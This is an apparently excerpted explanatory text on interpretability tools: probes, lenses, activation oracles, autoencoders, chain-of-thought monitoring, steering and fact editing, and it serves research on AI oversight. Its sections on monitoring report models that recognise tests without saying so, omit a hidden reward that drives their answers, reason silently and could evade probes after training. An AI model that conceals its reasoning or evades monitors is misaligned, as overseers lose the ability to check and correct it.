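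Older circuits have a similar weakness. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation. The 87% score for the circuit in GPT-2 small was measured using one way of silencing the other heads, and another way might give a different score.

One remedy is to decide beforehand what result would count against the explanation. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this for rhymes. They would say that a model had planned a word only if something inside the model predicted the word before the model wrote it and also affected what the model wrote.

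## Can a model's internal state be read while it runs?

An attribution graph takes hours to study and explains a single token. Someone supervising a running model often needs less detail, and may only want to know whether the model currently represents a conversation as a test, not how that representation formed. The simplest tool for this is a linear classifier that detects one property chosen in advance. The most ambitious is a second language model that describes an activation in ordinary English.

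### Linear probes

A linear probe takes a model's activations as its input and estimates whether some concept is present. Its formula is the same as the film-review classifier's:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token, σ is the sigmoid function, and p is the estimated probability. To build a probe for French, a researcher runs the model on passages in French and in other languages, records h for each one, and fits w and b to the labels without changing the model. A cruder method skips the fitting and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as w. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version, in which a model with three neurons has average activations of (0.8, 0, 0.35) on text about cats, and that direction becomes the cat probe.

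A probe is the closest thing in an LLM to a hand-built feature. A person chooses and names the concept beforehand, and reading its value takes one multiplication per number in the stream. But a probe has no written definition, only the examples used to train it. If the French passages used to train a probe for French are mostly recipes, the probe may partly detect cooking. Astral Codex Ten adds that a model may use different directions to represent cats as pets, as animals in biology and as metaphors, so a probe built from one kind of text may miss the others.

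According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found they could extract parts of speech, semantic roles and even sentence length from a layer's activations. The survey warns that such findings need careful interpretation.

A probe may do well because it has learned the task itself, so researchers also test it on a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, such as 3 for "cat" and 1 for "run", and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which word goes with which number. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels is poor evidence about the model, while one that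 scores 95% and 60% is much better evidence. More flexible classifiers can memorise more, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as amnesic probing.

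Probes are still in regular use because they take little compute and can be used to answer a precise question. Anthropic used one to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test, and Astral Codex Ten reports estimates of 8% to 17%. The blog also warns against training a model to avoid triggering such a probe. If the concept helps the model perform its tasks, training may move it to another direction, where the probe no longer detects it.

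### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A probe is no help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. A lens instead produces a ranked list of words for any activation. The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix of weights with which a model scores every token after its last layer, and applies it early, to the residual stream of a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The function norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

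The logit lens works only if the middle layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the last layer uses (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant". A middle layer reverses these directions, and later layers swap them back. If the stream at the middle layer is (0.2, 1.0), the logit lens gives "ant" the higher score, though the model is representing a spider. Correcting this error would require knowing what later layers do to each number.

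Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate such a correction for Anthropic's Claude models. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number changes when someone slightly changes each input number. For layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

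The top line measures how a small change to the stream at position t affects the final layer at that position and every later position t′. The average covers a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text. In the two-dimensional example, J might be a table that swaps the two numbers and multiplies each by 0.9. The corrected vector would be (0.9, 0.18), and "spider" would come first.

Averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on its context. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, where the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely even though the two have no general connection. Averaging over a thousand prompts mostly cancels out such coincidences, leaving a direction for each token that tends to make the model say that token, now or later.

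The tuned lens, an earlier correction to the logit lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. They think the logit lens is still quite useful, especially in late layers, where it gives nearly the same results as the J-lens.

### What the J-lens found

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left the rest unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

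Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, a random swap of this kind changed the top answer to the one matching the new step in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6". The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a similar two-step route, but it needed a transcoder with 30 million latents, while the J-lens needs one matrix per layer.

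Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can express together. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether this small part was special, they built concept representations without the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

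| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model had "thought of": new item among the top five outputs | Questions with a hidden step: answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the naming test, the part of a typical concept's representation inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation but produced most of the effect. On the reasoning questions, the effect of changing the remainder fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers stopped that change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

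They also tested whether many different computations read from the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent in the same way. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The swap failed more often when the original word was weak in the lens beforehand, so the model may have represented those concepts in some other form.

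An experiment with a Spanish passage showed that a model can hold information in a form that only some tasks use, which matters to anyone who relies on probes. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whatever the model had to do with the passage. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, gave Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

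A line-breaking task gave an even clearer result. While a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, its J-lens showed no number words, though the model must have tracked the line length somehow. When asked for the length, the model answered "46" and number words appeared in the J-lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change the line breaks.

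The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a band of layers, but left in place those for words the model was about to output. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero when the band was wide, and performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

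Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many separate processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not the analogy holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations. It also distinguishes the J-space, a mathematical construction, from whatever working memory the model actually has. Monitoring a model requires only that the J-space work as a tool, and the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence for the workspace theory.

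### How far to trust a lens

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts whose names are a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words. The list also doesn't show how its items are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about spiders or to a claim that some other animal has eight legs. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists even in later layers.

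*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first of these layers and reached single digits only at the last. The replication calculated its Jacobians from fewer text sequences than the roughly one thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. GPT-2 is also much smaller than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a comparable J-space. The failure is a reason to test the lens on each new model before trusting it.

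Two refinements address the noise. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes the R-lens, which leaves the model's ordinary computation alone but changes how the calculation of the Jacobian passes backwards through certain nonlinear steps. This gives cleaner readings in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build on the R-lens with the J++ lens. They noticed that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values to the average, so they sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. They also filter out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals hidden intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the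 R-lens, but they describe their findings as preliminary.

Computing overhead is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* measured it on gpt2-medium and found that monitoring with a small dictionary added almost none to text generation. Coverage is a greater problem. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that a monitor could rely on the J-space alone, because a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. A worrying word in the lens is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

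### Asking a model about an activation

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe activations or answer questions about them, so it can express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user is probably a nurse who is worried about a patient".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind to answer any question someone might put to them. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. Early in the oracle's own computation, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the stream h at each placeholder:

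h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Scaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations, without adjustment.

Its training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions with known answers, and some required the oracle to predict the words before or after the ones that had produced the activations. The last kind can be made from any text, without human labels. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took only the equivalent of 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

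The hardest tests used information that was not in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle for the word, and it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a different test, in which a model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with this extra training, so its ability to read activations was fairly general.

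But at 21%, about four answers in five were still wrong. Starting a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, which requires no access to activations, beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

The question itself can also distort an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could raise or lower their scores by ten percentage points. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had narrower training data than Karvonen's, which probably made the problem worse. Still, asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian gives the oracle a plausible answer to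 guess.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same aim as a sparse autoencoder, but its readable part is a few paragraphs of English. It uses two copies of the target model:

1. The researchers take an activation h from the target, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
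2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². It also makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small distance.

Researchers can train this system on any text without knowing what the activations mean, because they compare each rebuilt activation with the original. The score is the fraction of the variation in the original activations that the rebuilt ones explain. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy.

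Copies of the target write nonsense at first, because they have never received such a vector as input. The researchers first train both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. The main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also become more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

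A description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned rabbits before the model wrote the line about a starving rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. The rhyme changed about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The description therefore captured something that influenced the model, but not precisely enough to replace the plan cleanly.

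### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The training rewards any text from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, even if it is false. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The finished versions seem mostly free of this problem, since shuffling the points in their descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only a little.

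An ordinary false statement can also help the reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser produced the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. The name may still push the rebuilt vector towards Korean court history about as well as a true statement would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting false claims on unrelated subjects. The pattern was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

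The researchers call the rate of false claims substantial and found that it stayed roughly level throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and treating the details with suspicion.

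These checks work by comparing claims about the text with the text itself, so they can't verify a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and it might infer something from an activation that the target model had not inferred itself. The starting summaries could encourage this, because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read.

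Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should affect the model's suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. The descriptions generally mentioned testing less often when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic. They mentioned it more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they pushed them away from it. This is fair evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it does not give the percentages an absolute meaning. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of the activations at the tokens next to that remark failed to mention this suspicion.

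Some information may also be impossible to put into words. The researchers give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even when other tools can detect it. An NLA is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes a full reading impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe or a lens can run all the time, and an investigator can save the NLA for passages that look suspicious.

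### The model's own written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Reading it is the easiest way for a supervisor to monitor a model, and it requires no access to activations.

The written steps often help the model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. They infer that the steps store results the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space, so someone who reads them would see part of the computation.

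A model's written account of its computation can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that it had carried the 1 in an addition it had done another way. A model can also give an answer that doesn't match its correct written steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations kept arriving at 24.

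Omissions are harder for a reader to notice. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even one with it, but it never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. The setting is artificial, and the effect depended on details of the prompt. The researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

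The same gap appears on a larger scale when Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected one. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

The J-lens also shows that a model can work on one thing while it writes another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to silently evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", though neither number appeared in the copied sentence. Larger models tended to succeed at such silent tasks more often. If that trend continues, more capable models may be able to do more reasoning that doesn't appear in what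 they write.

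## Can one behaviour be changed without disturbing the rest?

Researchers often change a model's internal state to test an explanation, as when they replaced "spider" with "ant" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6". Such a test can still be useful if the change spoils the model's next sentence, but someone who wants to keep using the model needs the rest of its behaviour to stay intact. The designer of the film-review classifier could remove the influence of pronouns by setting one weight to zero, and could calculate beforehand how this would affect any review. Two methods are roughly equivalent for language models. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and model editing rewrites some of the weights.

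### Adding and subtracting a direction

The simplest direction for steering is one that can also serve as a crude probe, the difference between two groups' average activations:

w = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

h′ = h + αw

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on text that shows the behaviour and h⁻ for those on text that does not. Researchers usually scale w to length 1. The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour.

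Suppose a developer wants to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the facts. The developer collects sycophantic and candid answers to the same questions. In a toy model where each activation is a pair of numbers, activations average (5, 4) on the sycophantic answers and (1, 1) on the candid ones. The difference is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Steering with α = −2.5 adds −2.5 times this scaled vector, which changes an activation of (4, 3) to (2, 1.5).

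If the first number represents agreement and the second represents warmth, steering has halved the model's warmth along with its agreement, because the sycophantic examples happened to be friendlier. The developer could fix this by adding warm, candid answers to the examples, but only after noticing the problem, and the numbers in a real residual stream have no labels. A more basic difference from the pronoun repair is that αw changes the activations even when the model is not flattering anyone, whereas the repair left the score of a review without pronouns exactly the same.

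A latent from a sparse autoencoder can also supply the direction. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was held far above its normal strength. The model brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject, which showed that the latent affects what its label suggests. But it was a poor edit compared with the pronoun weight, because it changed almost every answer.

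Researchers have since found directions for broader traits. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors starts from a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes one set of instructions that encourage the trait and another that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets. The researchers tested traits such as malice, sycophancy and making things up, and could use a vector to monitor a trait as well as to change it.

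One use concerned emergent misalignment, a surprising effect of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI researchers later found latents that helped explain this, including one associated with toxic characters, and could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by steering with them. Anthropic researchers found that subtracting a trait's persona vector after training reduced the trait but could harm the model's general abilities. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards did less harm, probably because the vector already supplied the trait, so training changed the weights less in that direction.

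### Steering against simpler methods

These cases show that steering can work, but they do not compare it with simply asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model generated 72 examples that contained it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. They then tested whether each steering method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

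A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0, so an answer that discussed the concept but ignored the instruction would score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each direction, picked the best using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They separately measured how well most methods detected the concept in text, using AUC, the same measure as in the pneumonia study.

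| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead was larger on the nine-billion-parameter model than on the two-billion-parameter one. Increasing the strength of a direction made the model follow instructions less well under every steering method.

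The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at adding them. This can happen because a probe's weights have to cancel out whatever else affects the activations. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two numbers, while an unrelated disturbance raises both equally. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first. Steering along the same direction would push the second number down, which the concept never does, so the direction that best detects the concept is not a good one for adding it.

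Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling latents with the tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 latents whose activity best matched a tag and chose a steering strength for each. In several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they steered less well than prompting. Latents still steered fairly well when the researchers stopped filtering them by their effect on the output, so a well-tested label was a good predictor of what a latent would do.

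But AxBench sampled its concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents with the best labels from dictionaries of about 131,000. Their experiment shows that some latents steer well, but a developer who wants to change a particular behaviour may find no good latent for it. They think the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. They also doubt that steering is useful in production, because they consider it an exercise in "*controlled* damage".

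An average score can also hide failures on individual inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of them. In the film-review classifier, by contrast, a weight has the same sign for every review. A developer who steers a language model therefore has to test the vector on the kinds of input the model will receive. The developer also could not tell from AxBench's scores for fluency and instruction-following whether the model had become worse at chemistry, for example.

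### Rewriting one fact

Editing the weights could be more precise, because the effect of an edit can depend on the model's input. The best-studied case is editing a single fact, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle tower.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

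1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

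Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as a store of pairs. A vector k that represents the subject is the key, and the layer's output, Wk, is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers compute a key k\* by averaging the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 different openings. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model say "Paris", while keeping its continuation of "Space Needle is a" much as it was. One formula puts the pair into the matrix:

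W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how the numbers in keys vary together, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Any other key k receives the same correction multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and keys have length 1, this fraction is the dot product of the two keys. A subject whose key is at right angles to the Space Needle's keeps its old output, while a dot product of 0.1 means the output changes a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. The edit is therefore much more selective than steering, though it can change every number in the matrix, about ten million in GPT-2 XL.

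In a test of 10,000 facts, 99.8% of ROME's edits succeeded on the original wording, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. When fine-tuning was limited in how far it could move each weight, 92.3% of edits succeeded on the original wording but only 47.2% when the question was reworded, so the model had often learned the wording more than the fact.

### Editing where the fact is not

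ROME seemed to show that understanding leads to control, since edits worked at the location that tracing identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact.

Across 652 facts, tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet edits to those usual layers still worked.

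Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by adding the same noise to the subject and requiring the edit to restore the true answer. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but ignoring them and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

In the original task, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict. It also makes a successful edit weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, because a strong enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can probably override what another layer contributes. Similarly, a researcher who changes some other part of a model and gets the expected behaviour has found a place from which the behaviour can be controlled, but the model may not normally produce it there.

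### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date requires changing many facts. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. It balances storing the new key-value pairs against preserving a sample of old ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists "surgical" updates among the strengths of ROME and MEMIT, but this description does not fit what happens after many edits.

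In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, to replace true facts with false ones. After editing with MEMIT, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in only 66% of cases, and its score on facts about related subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89% to 52%. ROME did about as badly.

AlphaEdit protects old facts by restricting how an edit can change W. Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions that these keys do not use, called the null space, and project every change to W onto those directions. Suppose each key has three numbers and the third is zero in every old key. If the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8), AlphaEdit can use only the 0.8. Old keys have a zero in that position, so the edit cannot change their outputs.

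Of these methods, this one comes closest to the guarantee that the pronoun repair gave, and it helped. After the same 2,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, but the score on related facts still fell to 68%. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and even for these it holds only approximately in practice, because real keys use every direction a little and the method has to treat small values as zero.

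The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 the success rate was 48–49% in all four models they tested, about the level expected from choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. At 10,000 it recovered to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in the larger Llama model, but they could not say whether the recovery was real or due to a fault in the evaluation. By then the same Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones had also declined sharply, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

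AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method depends on details of a model's design, such as whether the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, as Gemma 2 does. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the usual scores were good. A fault in the published code caused part of this problem, and the rest remains unexplained.

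### From facts to curvature

The usual scores look good partly because they only compare the probabilities of two answers, or give the model the correct beginning of an answer. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, instead let edited models write their own answers and had another model judge them. They also propose a different form of protection. AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's outputs the same for old facts, but outputs can often change without making the model any worse. CrispEdit limits the damage directly, by requiring the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text to stay nearly constant. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the damage is roughly

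½ Δθᵀ G Δθ

where G describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If G is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving the first by 0.1 costs 0.5 and moving the second by 0.1 costs 0.00005. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts but removes from every step the directions with high curvature. A full G would be far too big to store for a language model, so the researchers approximate it from two smaller matrices per layer.

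They made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. These are the results for ZsRE, one of three sets of facts, with GSM8K (school mathematics) as a second measure of general ability:

| Method | Edits that worked, with question-answering context | Edits that worked, without it | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
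| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit took about four minutes, not counting the curvature measurements it can reuse, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. But on the other two sets of facts, more of AlphaEdit's edits worked when the prompt had no added context (50.5% against 38.4% on one set, and 73.9% against 28.4% on the other), though it left the model with lower general ability both times.

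The five preserved benchmark scores are good evidence that the damage was limited, but Ikram and colleagues did not test refusals, which Suresh and Hariharan had found AlphaEdit to harm. The edits themselves are less impressive, since CrispEdit's success on ZsRE fell to 69.0% when the question was reworded, even with the added context.

### Taking a concept out

A developer may want to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make weapons. Removal is harder to test than changing a fact, because a model that no longer answers a question may still contain the information.

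Barez and colleagues use PISCES, a 2025 method, as their example of concept erasure. It breaks down the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream into labelled features, finds those that match the unwanted concept, and edits the weights to remove them. Of the weight-editing methods described here, PISCES depends most on labelled features, so gaps in the labels limit what it can remove. When a rare concept has no feature of its own, some knowledge of it may remain.

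Relearning is a severe test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model. In 2024 Deeb and Roger applied several removal methods, retrained the resulting models on some of the removed facts, and tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered most of their lost accuracy. The retraining could not have taught them those answers, so the removal methods must have made the knowledge hard to reach without deleting it. These experiments predate PISCES, which resisted relearning better than earlier methods in its developers' tests, though this does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The risk is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain them.

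### Control without understanding the parts

Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning do not require knowing what any direction or neuron represents. In AxBench, prompting was the best method for adding a concept to an answer, and deleting the instruction restores the original model exactly. The case for specialised methods is clearer when changing thousands of facts, since ordinary fine-tuning made fewer than half the edits work on ZsRE and lowered the model's mathematics score by almost a third.

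But the most successful of those methods has moved away from interpretability. ROME was based on a theory of where models store facts. CrispEdit fine-tunes five layers together, uses no key for the subject, and needs only a measure of which changes would raise the loss. It would work the same way even if none of the model's neurons could be interpreted. Better control of language models therefore doesn't by itself show that people understand them better.

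Steering still has an advantage over prompting when a prompt would interfere with the behaviour being studied. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may make it suspect a test. Researchers can instead weaken the model's internal representation of being tested without mentioning tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some damage to the model's other abilities is acceptable in such an experiment, provided the researchers also steer with unrelated directions to see how much of the change in behaviour comes from the damage alone.

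## Can language models be built with readable parts from the start?

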